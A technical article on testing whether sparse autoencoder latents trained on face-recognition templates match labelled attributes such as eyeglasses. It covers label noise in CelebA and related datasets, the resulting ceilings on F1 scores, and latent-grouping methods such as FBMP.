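# Testing sparse autoencoder features against labelled attributes, with faces as the main case

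## What a sparse autoencoder learns and what it would mean for a feature to be real

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes an activation vector, a list of numbers from inside the larger network, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for. In a network that recognises faces, one direction might correspond to baldness and another to eyeglasses. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call SAEs a standard tool of that field and list several systematic ways they fail.

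An SAE's results are hard to check because, for most networks, nobody has a list of the properties the network represents. If a unit seems to fire on people in glasses, there is no reference to check it against. Faces are a promising test case because large photograph collections come with attribute labels, which are recorded values of known properties such as whether a person wears glasses, their age, or their head angle in degrees. A face-recognition network also condenses each photograph into a single vector, the face template, which is often only 512 numbers long, so the SAE has just one compact vector per photograph to decompose. Whether the labels can serve as a reference depends on what one wants the SAE to have found.

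### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons in a network respond to only one thing, as a neuron for glasses would, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier.

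The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. Call a property that the network itself represents a feature. The hypothesis then says that an activation vector $x$ of $n$ numbers is a sum

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m \gg n,$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength. On any one input nearly all the $a_j$ are zero, because a single photograph shows only a few of the many things that faces can show.

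More than $n$ directions cannot all be perpendicular in $n$ dimensions, so they interfere. Zhao writes out the cost. Give every direction unit length and measure feature $i$ by projecting $x$ onto it:

$$\langle f_i, x\rangle = a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j \langle f_i, f_j\rangle.$$

The first term is the signal and the rest is cross-talk. Sparsity keeps the cross-talk tolerable. In 512 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have an inner product of about 0.04 in size. If 31 other features are active at equal strength, their contributions partly cancel and add up to roughly a quarter of the signal. If 500 were active, the cross-talk would be about as large as the signal. Rare properties can therefore share the space with little interference, while common ones, or ones the network must read precisely, tend to get directions that overlap less with others. A neuron is one coordinate axis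 in this space, and it fires for unrelated things because many feature directions lie partly along it.

Superposition is still a hypothesis. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons for every feature, and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable directions even without superposition. The assumption that every feature is a straight direction also has known exceptions.

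### How the autoencoder tries to undo it

An SAE tries to recover the terms of the sum from $x$ alone. Its encoder turns $x$ into a long vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j.$$

Each index $j$ is a latent. It has a direction $d_j$, fixed after training, and an activation $z_j$ that varies with the input. The full set of directions is the dictionary. (Much of the literature calls latents "features" as well, which blurs the very question of whether the two coincide.) In its classic form, training minimises

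$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\,\big],$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the activations, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Counting the nonzero activations would be a more direct penalty, but that count has a zero gradient almost everywhere and so gives the optimiser nothing to follow. The substitute has a loophole: the SAE could shrink every activation and lengthen every $d_j$ to compensate, lowering the penalty with no gain in sparsity. Implementations usually close it by holding the $d_j$ at unit length.

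*SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on about 17 million face templates of 512 numbers each. Each dictionary had 8,192 latents, of which an average of 32 were active per face. Training took about twenty minutes on one graphics card.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity, as Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, observe:

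- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty above, which also drags down the activations of latents that ought to fire strongly.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and zeroes the rest.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the $Bk$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a plain one.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and lets a value through unchanged once it clears the threshold.
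- A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, so that a small first group of latents has to reconstruct $x$ by itself.

### A loss with no term for meaning

All of these designs are trained with a term for reconstruction and a term or constraint for sparsity, and nothing in the training objective refers to glasses, faces or meaning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the working premise that doing well on reconstruction and sparsity will align the learned directions with the network's own.

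There is a decent argument for the premise. If a code uses all its coordinates all the time, one can rotate the coordinates and reconstruct just as well, so no single coordinate means anything in particular. Requiring sparsity rules out most rotations, because they turn a code with few active entries into one with many. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a sharper version in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Their assumption is that activations are sparse sums of sufficiently distinct directions, which the inputs combine freely enough. Under that assumption, no other exact dictionary can use fewer directions per input, and any smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many on some inputs. In that sense, the true dictionary is the only efficient choice. The result depends on the assumption, and Peng and colleagues grant that a sceptic could read so strong a conclusion as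 evidence against it.

The argument also weakens when attributes always occur together or vary continuously. If every bearded man in the training photographs also wore glasses, and nobody else did, a single "beard and glasses" direction would reconstruct the data as well as two separate ones while using fewer active latents. No amount of further training on those photographs would separate them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes the continuous case, using SAEs trained on points around a circle, which is a single two-dimensional object. The SAEs could slightly lower their loss by covering the circle with more and more latents, each firing on a shorter arc. They might split a head's turn from left to right in the same way. In both cases, an SAE can achieve a low loss with latents that don't match what we would call natural units.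 Korznikov and colleagues found the same gap in synthetic data, where SAEs with respectable reconstruction missed most of the directions that had generated the data.

So a trained SAE is best treated as a set of proposals, which is nearly how Zhao puts it. We then need to know what would confirm a proposal.

### Four things "real" can mean

Suppose an SAE trained on face templates has a latent that looks like an eyeglasses latent. Someone who calls it real could mean any of four things.

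1. It matches a direction the network uses. The network has its own direction for glasses, that direction affects what the network does, and the latent points the same way.
2. It matches a property people can name. The latent fires on faces with glasses and stays silent on faces without them.
3. It responds when the property changes. Put glasses on the same face, leave everything else alone, and the latent switches on; take them off and it switches off.
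4. It reappears in other training runs. Start training again from different random weights, and a latent with nearly the same direction turns up.

Barez and colleagues include two of these in their definition of a feature, which must both predict the presence of a concept and causally influence it. In practice, the evidence for each claim comes from a different experiment, and the results can conflict.

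Agreement with labels is the easiest evidence to obtain, but also the easiest to misread. If most people with glasses in a photograph collection are over sixty, a latent for wrinkled skin will agree quite well with the label "wears glasses", but drawing glasses on a twenty-year-old won't activate it. To catch such false matches, Klotz and colleagues built pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a solid and then a striped belly. In their experiments, larger dictionaries contained better matches to the labels, but the matched latents tended to respond less faithfully to the edits.

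The eyeglasses latents that Todorov and colleagues found clearly encode glasses, but the network seems to rely on them little to recognise people. The team added the latent's direction to a face template and turned the result back into a picture with a separate decoder network. This reverses the single-attribute edit by changing the latent and inspecting the picture. CLIP, an image-and-text model, then scored the pictures for glasses. Its confidence rose by as much as 0.93 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the altered template kept a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the original. When the team pushed templates much harder along every direction in each dictionary, verification barely suffered. In the worst case, the share of same-person pairs wrongly rejected rose from 0.23% to 0.73%.

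The experiment shows that a latent can control the visible attribute while having little effect on the network's face-matching decisions. It is weaker evidence than it seems that face matching makes almost no use of the glasses direction. The threshold was lenient enough to accept one impostor pair in a hundred, and the networks made hardly any errors on these photographs to begin with, so matching could depend on the direction without the test revealing it.

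Reappearance across training runs is a different criterion because it doesn't require a human concept. A latent usually counts as reappearing if its cosine similarity with the closest latent in the other run is above 0.7, the threshold adopted in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026). A latent could return in every run and track some regularity of lighting or image compression that nobody has a name for. It could also return in every run and wrongly merge two separate attributes. If beards and glasses always occur together in the training set, training favours merging them in every new SAE.

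A latent may also be real even if it doesn't reappear in another training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents were shared across runs in one large language-model SAE. But Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report that unstable latents often reflect a small subspace that recurs across runs but is divided differently in each. One run might divide glasses into thick and thin frames, another into dark and clear lenses. Each latent would fire on real glasses and respond to an edit, but none would have an exact match in the other run.

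### Two definitions of recovery

We need a criterion for saying that an SAE found the glasses feature, and Peng and colleagues give two. Let $f_i$ be the true direction of feature $i$, $a_i(x)$ its true activation on input $x$, and $\eta$ a chosen threshold below 1.

The SAE recovers the direction if some latent $j$ satisfies

$$\cos(d_j, f_i) > \eta.$$

It recovers the activation pattern if, for some latent $j$ and some threshold $\tau$,

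$$F_1\big(\mathbf{1}\{a_i > 0\},\ \mathbf{1}\{z_j > \tau\}\big) > \eta.$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of the latent's activations that are correct) and recall (the fraction of true cases it detects). If 200 of 1,000 faces have glasses, and a latent exceeds its threshold on 180 faces, 140 of them with glasses, then precision is 0.78, recall is 0.70 and F1 is 0.74. The wrinkle latent imagined above could easily reach the same score.

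The two criteria are not interchangeable. Take a general feature, eyewear, with direction $f_1$, and a specific one, sunglasses, with direction $f_2$, so that eyewear is active whenever sunglasses are. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 = (a_1 + \lambda a_2)\, f_1 + a_2\,(f_2 - \lambda f_1).$$

Both sides give the same vector with the same number of terms, and the two activations on the right are positive on exactly the same faces as those on the left. But the sunglasses direction on the right is no longer $f_2$. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular and $\lambda = 2$, its cosine with the true direction is only 0.45. An SAE that learned the right-hand version would have a perfect F1 score for sunglasses but the wrong direction. The opposite failure also occurs, when a latent has the right direction but doesn't activate on some inputs because a more specific latent has absorbed them.

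Nobody knows $f_i$ for glasses in a face-recognition network, so researchers cannot test the direction directly. Instead, they substitute the label for $\mathbf{1}\{a_i > 0\}$ in the formula. Peng and colleagues do this with text, using known word prefixes, places and species; they choose the latent and the threshold on one part of the data and report F1 on another. The substitution assumes that the network represents the labelled attribute, but the label only records what is in the photograph. If the network discards glasses, the score will be low however good the SAE is. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained with labels on the same activations, helps to distinguish this case from a poor SAE by measuring how much of the attribute is linearly readable from those activations.

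An answer key can come from three sources. The first is a labelled domain, such as faces or the annotated bird images that Klotz and colleagues used, where people have recorded properties of each input and those records stand in for the feature's activations. The second is planted features. Experimenters generate artificial activations from directions they choose, as Korznikov and colleagues did, so they know both $f_i$ and $a_i$ exactly. The third is language-model explanations, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) outline in *Position*. A language model describes what a latent's strongest inputs have in common, and the score is how well that description predicts when the latent fires.

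## Face labels as known variables and how far they can be trusted

Labels on photographs can be used to check an SAE's features only if the labels are mostly right and the network represents what they describe. Eyeglasses come close to meeting both conditions. Labels such as "pointy nose" are too unreliable, and the network may not represent lighting.

### What the datasets contain

The most widely used labelled set is CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph has 40 true-or-false labels, including eyeglasses, wearing hat, smiling, big lips, attractive and male. Almost nothing is known about how the labels were made. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) found only one statement about it from the dataset's creators, that a professional labelling company did the work.

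CelebA has no race labels, but *FairFace* does. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected its 108,501 photographs, mostly from Flickr, and aimed for similar numbers in seven race groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Three crowd workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face, and a label was kept if at least two of them agreed. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and it was dropped if they couldn't agree either. Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on these labels and rechecked by hand the photographs where the model and the workers disagreed. This procedure catches many mistakes but misses those that the model shares with the workers.

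Laboratory datasets include fewer facts about the person and many more about the shooting conditions. Gross, Matthews and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-PIE*, photographed 337 people with 15 cameras and 18 flashes. Thirteen of the cameras stood at head height, 15 degrees apart. The flashes fired one at a time, and each camera took its 20 pictures within 0.7 seconds, so the face barely moved while the light changed. The dataset has 755,370 images and includes each person's gender, race, year of birth and whether they wore glasses. *The Extended Yale Face Database B* has 16,128 images of only 28 people, each photographed in 9 poses under 64 lighting conditions.

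In both laboratories the experimenters could vary pose and light separately, which nobody can do with photographs from the web. But they photographed a narrow range of people. About 70% of Multi-PIE's subjects were men, 60% were European-American, and their average age was 28.

The head angle and lamp position in a computer-rendered face are known exactly, because the rendering program takes them as inputs. *UIBVFEDPlus-Light* is a set of such faces with different expressions and lighting. However, a network trained on photographs may respond to rendered faces differently than to photographs.

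Some image generators produce realistic faces and have sliders for properties such as age or pose. GAN-Control, one such generator, was trained using attribute classifiers to define what each slider controls. A slider position is therefore less exact than a rendering parameter, and any error in those classifiers carries over to it.

### What each kind of label can certify

Head angle and light direction are measured, so a researcher can test at which angles a latent fires, as well as whether it fires at all. The measurements still contain small errors. Gross and colleagues had to replace some flashes during the collection, so a few flash positions may differ slightly from the calibrated ones. The recorded head angle is the camera's angle to the chair, which equals the head's angle only if the person faced straight ahead.

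Hats and glasses are plainly visible, so a label for them can be trusted to mean that the object is there. The remaining doubt is mostly about what counts as a hat or as wearing glasses. Two annotators working for Wu and colleagues independently labelled 1,000 CelebA photographs. They disagreed about glasses on three, all showing people who had pushed their glasses up onto their heads, and about hats on 14, mainly over scarves and visors.

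"Attractive" and "big nose" are judgements. There is no agreed width at which a nose becomes big, so the label shows only that some annotator thought it was. A latent that matches "attractive" perfectly would be a good model of what one labelling company's annotators found attractive.

Race and gender labels depend on social categories as well as on appearance. Kärkkäinen and Joo write that race is not a discrete concept and has to be defined before anyone collects data. They started from the US census categories and treated Latino as a race, although others often class it as an ethnicity. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few examples. Their labels record how crowd workers perceived a face. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) makes this explicit by using "black-annotated" instead of "Black". *Gendered Double Standards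 in CelebA* (2026) limits its findings on CelebA's "male" label to the binary category that outsiders assigned. So a latent that matches "male" tracks perceived gender, and even complete agreement among annotators would not make it evidence of how people identify.

Some labels come from another model. Todorov and colleagues score their training photographs for an attribute with either an attribute classifier or a vision-language model, which rates how well an image fits a written description. They use the highest-scoring photographs as positive examples and the lowest-scoring ones as negative examples. With this method they can look for attributes that nobody has annotated, such as a baseball hat, but they can show only that the latent agrees with the scoring model. They use different prompts to find a latent and to evaluate it, which protects against results that depend on the wording of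 one prompt, but not against systematic errors in the vision-language model itself.

### How often CelebA's labels are wrong

The experiment with two annotators shows which attributes people can label consistently. The annotators agreed on at least 95% of the photographs for only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed on 512 of the 1,000 photographs for high cheekbones, 490 for pointy nose and 466 for oval face, about as often as if they had tossed coins.

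To test the labels that come with CelebA, Wu and colleagues used the fact that the same picture often appears in it twice, with a different crop or brightness. They found 5,068 such pairs. Since both pictures show the same face, their labels ought to be identical, yet every attribute had at least some contradictions, from 10 pairs for eyeglasses to 860 for pointy nose. A raw count flatters rare attributes, because two random labels for baldness would nearly always both be "false". The team therefore divided each count by the number of contradictions to expect from random labels with the same share of "true":

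$$P_{\text{in}} = \frac{N_{\text{differ}}}{2q(1-q)\,N_{\text{pairs}}},$$

where $q$ is the share of photographs with the label. Zero means perfect consistency and 1 means random labelling. The score was 0.005 for male, 0.022 for eyeglasses and 0.425 for pointy nose.

Consistent labels can still be wrong. For the 12 attributes that people can label reliably, two people therefore went through at least 500 photographs with each original value and settled on a correct answer. The errors were very lopsided:

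| CelebA label | Wrong when "true" | Wrong when "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Wearing hat | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Wearing necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% |

Wu and colleagues can only guess at the causes. Short stubble makes beards ambiguous. For necklaces, the labelling company may have looked at whole photographs, while the audit used images cropped to the face. Face-recognition networks usually get a tight crop as well. If the necklace is outside the crop, the label is correct for the photograph but useless for the network, and an SAE would score lower for missing something that wasn't in its data.

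Other checks also found many errors. *MAAD-Face* (2020) put the accuracy of CelebA's labels at 85%, but cautioned that its figures are indicators, not absolute values. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) estimated that 15% of the photographs are mislabelled, or about 30,000 in the full set, and noted that the "no beard" tag is often missing where it should apply. The 15% error rate implied by *MAAD-Face* matches this estimate only by coincidence, since it counts labels rather than photographs. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) also found errors in the identities, such as pictures of Jennifer Lopez grouped with those of Jennifer Driver. It described CelebA's gender labels as often incorrect, which is hard to reconcile with the low error rates for "male" in the audit.

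### The best score a perfect latent can get

Even a small rate of label errors limits how high the matching score can go. Suppose 500 of 10,000 faces have glasses, and 2% of the labels are flipped at random. Ten of the 500 faces with glasses are then labelled as having none, and 190 of the 9,500 faces without glasses are labelled as having them. The dataset now has 680 faces labelled as wearing glasses, of which 490 do.

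A perfect latent fires on exactly the 500 faces that really have glasses, and 490 of these are labelled as having glasses. Its precision is 490/500, or 0.98, but its recall is only 490/680, or 0.72, because 680 faces carry the label. Label errors alone therefore reduce its F1 score to 0.83.

In general, if a share $p$ of faces has the attribute and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, a perfect latent scores

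$$F_1 = \frac{2p(1-\varepsilon)}{2p+\varepsilon(1-2p)}.$$

With 2% of labels flipped, the highest possible score is 0.98 for an attribute that half of all faces have, and 0.49 for one that only 1% have. The rare attribute's limit is lower because many more faces lack it and can be wrongly labelled as having it. This is a problem when testing SAEs, because their latents are supposed to be rarely active. A score of 0.80 for glasses in the example above would be close to the best possible, while the same score for "smiling" could be improved considerably.

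CelebA's actual label errors aren't symmetric, so the ceiling has to be worked out for each attribute. About 6.5% of faces are labelled as wearing eyeglasses, and with the error rates from the audit, a perfect eyeglasses latent would still score about 0.95. The ceiling for baldness is much lower, at about 0.64. In 10,000 faces, about 210 are labelled bald, but only about 120 of those really are, and another 40 bald faces lack the label.

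### Learnable labels can still be wrong

One way to see which labels are usable is to train a classifier on them. If a network trained to predict a label from the image can't do so, there is little reason to expect an SAE latent to match that label. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for four image classifiers trained on cropped CelebA photographs to help measure edits made with SAE latents. The weakest of the four, ViT-B/16, had an F1 of 0.91 for smiling, 0.86 for eyeglasses and 0.34 for big lips. The table shows the classifiers alongside the consistency tests of Wu and colleagues.

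| Attribute | Annotators disagree, per 1,000 | Inconsistency on duplicates | F1, ViT-B/16 | F1, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 0.022 | 0.86 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Wearing hat | 14 | 0.045 | 0.82 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Smiling | 141 | 0.077 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 0.136 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Attractive | 377 | 0.193 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Big nose | 286 | 0.157 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 0.425 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
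| Big lips | 206 | 0.129 | 0.34 | 0.41–0.45 |

The four classifiers' scores for big lips are not strictly comparable, because about a third of the test faces carry the label in one classifier's results and about 15% do in the other three. But all four scores are poor. When faces with the label and faces without it are given equal weight, the classifiers were right 61 to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

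Two people judging the same faces for high cheekbones agreed no better than chance, yet classifiers predict CelebA's label for the attribute well, with an F1 of up to 0.87. Evidently the labelling company followed a consistent rule that the two annotators didn't share. Perhaps its staff tended to apply the label when a smile raised the cheeks. A classifier can learn the rule without learning anything about bone structure.

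Wu and colleagues tested this kind of failure with "mouth slightly open". They corrected the labels by hand and with automatic checks, which raised the share of faces labelled as having an open mouth from 48% to 63%. Four classifiers trained and tested on the original labels were about 94% accurate. The same kind of classifier, still trained on the original labels, was only 85 or 86% accurate when tested on the corrected ones. Training on the corrected labels as well raised accuracy to more than 95%. Heat maps of the image regions that mattered most to one of the classifiers concentrated on the mouth when it was trained on the corrected labels, but had no clear focus there when it was trained on the original ones. The classifiers could therefore predict the original labels accurately without quite learning whether a mouth is open.

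Baldness seems to follow the same pattern. Three of the four classifiers that He and colleagues trained scored between 0.74 and 0.77, well above the 0.64 that a perfect detector of real baldness would get. They can only have done so by predicting the labelling company's mistakes, or its broader idea of what counts as bald. If a researcher picks the SAE latent that agrees best with CelebA's "bald" label, a latent for receding hair might likewise score higher than one for actual baldness.

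One safeguard that takes little work is to relabel a few hundred of the photographs where the latent and the label disagree. Allowing a third answer also helps. Wu and colleagues marked 797 photographs as "information not visible" for the mouth, for instance because the person was holding a microphone in front of it. Annotators who can only choose true or false have to guess in such cases, and the guess then raises or lowers the latent's score.

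### Whether face networks represent these attributes

Better labels wouldn't help if the network didn't encode the attribute. A face-recognition network is trained only on labels of people's identities, not on attributes such as glasses or hats, but there is good evidence that it learns many attributes anyway.

Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) reported an early result in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*. They trained a network called DeepID2+ on about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people and tested its 512 top-layer neurons on people it had never been trained on. For some attributes, the best single neuron was about 97% accurate, with both classes weighted equally. About half of the neurons were active on any given face, so they were much less sparse than SAE latents, despite the paper's title.

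Diniz and Schwartz (2021) made a more thorough search in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*. They trained a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, to identify the people in VGGFace2, a large face collection. They then tried to predict each of CelebA's 40 attributes from every convolutional layer, using the whole layer, its eight best neurons or a single neuron. Using a single neuron gave accuracies of 96.1% for eyeglasses, 96.2% for male and 96.3% for wearing a hat. Networks trained specifically to predict attributes did less than four percentage points better. For oval face and necklaces, even the best whole layer reached only 60% and 63%, which is unsurprising because those labels are unreliable.

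An accuracy of 96% overstates how closely the hat neuron matches its label, because only about 4% of CelebA's faces are labelled as wearing a hat. If the neuron were right 96.3% of the time both with and without a hat, it would raise nearly as many false alarms on the many hatless faces as it made correct detections, and its F1 would be about 0.69.

Where the information sits in the network also matters. Many attributes were readable from the earliest layers, but Diniz and Schwartz concede that this may mean little, because those layers can hold more than 800,000 numbers and almost any simple property might be predictable from that many. Towards the end of the network, where the face template comes from, the eight best neurons predicted most attributes much less well than the whole layer did. The information was still there but spread over many neurons, and in that situation an SAE could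 improve on reading neurons one by one.

Diniz and Schwartz take the high accuracy for glasses and hats as a sign that the network uses these accessories to recognise people, since many people have favourites. But an attribute can be readable without being used for recognition, and the template edits by Todorov and colleagues gave little evidence of such use.

### Why pose and lighting may be missing

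A few attributes became harder to predict with depth, among them pale skin, blur and the position of the mouth. They have in common that they change from one photograph of a person to the next. Training for identity gives the network a reason to discard them, because it rewards similar templates for all photographs of the same person. If $f$ is the network, $x$ a photograph and $t$ a change that leaves the person the same, such as moving the lamp, the ideal outcome is

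$$f(t(x)) \approx f(x).$$

If moving the lamp left the template exactly as it was, no SAE trained on templates could contain a latent for the lamp's position.

Real face-recognition networks don't give every photograph of a person the same template. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, measured the average distance between templates on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular. For one version of ArcFace, a standard face-recognition network, the distance was 0.29 between photographs of the same person and nearly 1 between photographs of different people. Templates could therefore still carry information about pose, expression and lighting.

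To see which attributes shape the templates, Leroy and colleagues used photographs of 1,965 people from CelebA to compare distances between faces that share an attribute with distances between faces that don't. In all five networks, the attributes that made the most difference tended to be those that stay the same across a person's photographs, such as "male", rather than those that change, such as "smiling". The rank correlations between an attribute's effect on distance and its variability within a person ranged from −0.57 to −0.66. Label noise may account for part of this, because a wrong label makes an attribute seem to vary within a person and also reduces the measured difference between the two groups of faces.

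Their other experiment avoids CelebA's labels. They generated more than 120,000 faces with GAN-Control, changing one attribute at a time while keeping the person the same, and recorded the direction in which each template moved. Write $v_a(e)$ for that direction, scaled to length 1, when attribute $a$ changes slightly at template $e$. The "invariance energy" is the average of

$$1 - v_a(e)\cdot v_a(e')$$

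over pairs of nearby templates $e$ and $e'$ of the same person. It is 0 if the attribute always pushes neighbouring templates the same way, and about 1 if the directions are unrelated. Across FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace, three widely used networks, the energy was highest for contrast and illumination and lowest for head angle and age.

This measure is useful for thinking about SAEs because it depends on the direction of the movement, not its size. When the energy is high, a change of lighting may still alter the template, but in a direction that varies between photographs. A latent has one fixed direction, so it couldn't represent such a change. Low energy is more promising, but a single latent may still not be enough, since the shared direction might differ between people.

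Leroy and colleagues also showed that training can produce this invariance. They fine-tuned ArcFace and AdaFace on generated faces in which only one attribute varied within each person. In both networks, each attribute's energy rose most when that attribute varied. A network's training photographs therefore partly determine which latents an SAE can later find in it. For example, a network trained on passport photographs, in which head angle barely varies, would probably not become insensitive to head angle.

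The low energy for head angle means that networks keep some information about pose, although the argument about identity might suggest they would discard it. Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019) report a compatible result in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* They trained a second network to estimate how informative a layer is about an attribute. By this estimate, the final layer was most informative about age, then sex, then yaw, the left-right angle of the head. All three became less recoverable as training for identity went on, but the paper doesn't report that any of them vanished.

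If an SAE trained on face templates has no latent for lighting, the most likely explanation is that the face network didn't encode it, unless a linear probe can read lighting from the same templates. A missing latent for age or head angle is stronger evidence against the SAE, because the networks clearly remain sensitive to both.

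## Scoring the match between latents and labels

An SAE latent gives a number for every face, while most attribute labels are yes or no. To compare the two, a researcher turns each latent's activations into yes-or-no answers, counts how often they agree with the label, and picks the latent that agrees most often. A dictionary has thousands of latents, so some will agree with a label by luck. A matching score therefore means little until we know what a worthless dictionary would have scored.

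### From activations to a score

Klotz and colleagues set out the basic procedure for image networks:

1. Run every labelled image through the network and the SAE, and record each latent's activation.
2. Count a latent as firing on an image if its activation is above zero.
3. For each attribute, compare the firing of every latent with the label and compute F1.
4. Keep the latent with the highest F1 for that attribute.
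5. Average these best scores over all attributes.

F1 combines the precision $P$ and the recall $R$ of the latent's firing. In terms of counts, it is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where TP is the number of images where the latent fires and the label is "true", FP the number where it fires and the label is "false", and FN the number where it stays silent although the label is "true". Unlike accuracy, F1 gives no credit for silence on the many faces that lack a rare attribute. One of the CelebA classifiers that He and colleagues trained is right about double chins on 96.7% of the test photographs, but its F1 is only 0.60.

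Step 4 is called one-to-one matching, which is slightly misleading because the same latent may be the best match for several attributes. A stricter rule, Hungarian assignment, uses each latent at most once and finds the pairing with the best total score. Chanin (2026) uses it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* to compare learned directions with planted ones.

Scores for single attributes are more informative than the average in step 5. On CelebA, the average would combine the score for eyeglasses with the score for pointy noses, an attribute labelled too inconsistently for any latent to do well. The average also excludes every unmatched latent, which means at least 8,152 of them when 8,192 latents are matched one-to-one with 40 attributes. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched latents track low-level or background properties that nobody has annotated.

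### Joining latents that share an attribute

Suppose 200 of 1,000 faces have glasses. Latent A fires on 100 faces with sunglasses and 10 faces without glasses. Latent B fires on 90 faces with clear lenses and 10 other faces without glasses.

| | Fires on | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 110 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Latent B | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
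| A or B | 210 | 190 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The SAE has learned nearly all of the glasses attribute but splits it between two latents, so one-to-one matching would give a score of only 0.65.

Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), which Klotz and colleagues introduced, searches for such groups. It keeps a list of the faces with glasses that it has still to account for, which at the start is all 200. Each round then goes as follows:

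1. Pick the latent whose firing best matches the remaining list.
2. Strike from the list every face on which that latent fires.
3. Join the latent to those already chosen by logical OR, so that the group fires whenever any member does.
4. Compare the group with the original label. If F1 has not improved, discard the new latent and stop.

The search picks A in the first round, leaving 100 faces on the list. In the second round, B fires on 90 of those 100 and on 10 other faces, so its F1 against the list is 0.90. Adding B raises the group's F1 against the full label to 0.93, so the search keeps it. Suppose the best remaining candidate fires on 5 of the 10 faces still on the list, but also on 15 more people without glasses. Adding it would lower the group's F1 to 0.91, so the search stops and keeps only A and B.

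The stopping rule is more lenient than it looks. If a new latent adds $t$ correct faces and $f$ false alarms to the group, a little algebra shows that F1 rises exactly when

$$\frac{t}{t+f} > \frac{F_1}{2},$$

where $F_1$ is the group's score before the addition. At 0.93, FBMP would accept a latent even if only 47% of the faces it added wore glasses.

Working from the remaining list keeps the group useful. Taking the latents with the best individual scores would select near-copies of A, which add nothing. Klotz and colleagues compared the two methods on a Matryoshka SAE for everyday photographs, using groups of ten latents. Taking the top ten individually scored 0.08 above an untrained SAE for a dictionary of 256 latents and 0.16 above for one of 2,048. FBMP scored 0.34 and 0.40.

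Since OR can only add faces, a false alarm that enters the group never leaves it. The first pick therefore matters a lot. Imagine a latent D that fires on 350 faces, 180 of them with glasses. Its F1 is 0.655, just ahead of A's 0.645, so a search guided by F1 would start with D. After that, even a perfect set of further latents could not lift the group above 0.70. To avoid this, FBMP can choose latents by a score that favours precision,

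$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R},\qquad \beta\le 1.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, A scores 0.78 and D only 0.56, and the search starts with A. Klotz and colleagues recommend this setting, with at most three latents per group, because scores level off beyond three. When they allowed 20, half of the 312 bird attributes in their data still used five or fewer. The method is greedy, so it may miss the best possible group, but an exhaustive search would be impractical. (Their printed formula for the average joins the latents by AND, though the text and the algorithm use OR. With AND, latents A and B would score zero, as they never fire on the same face.)

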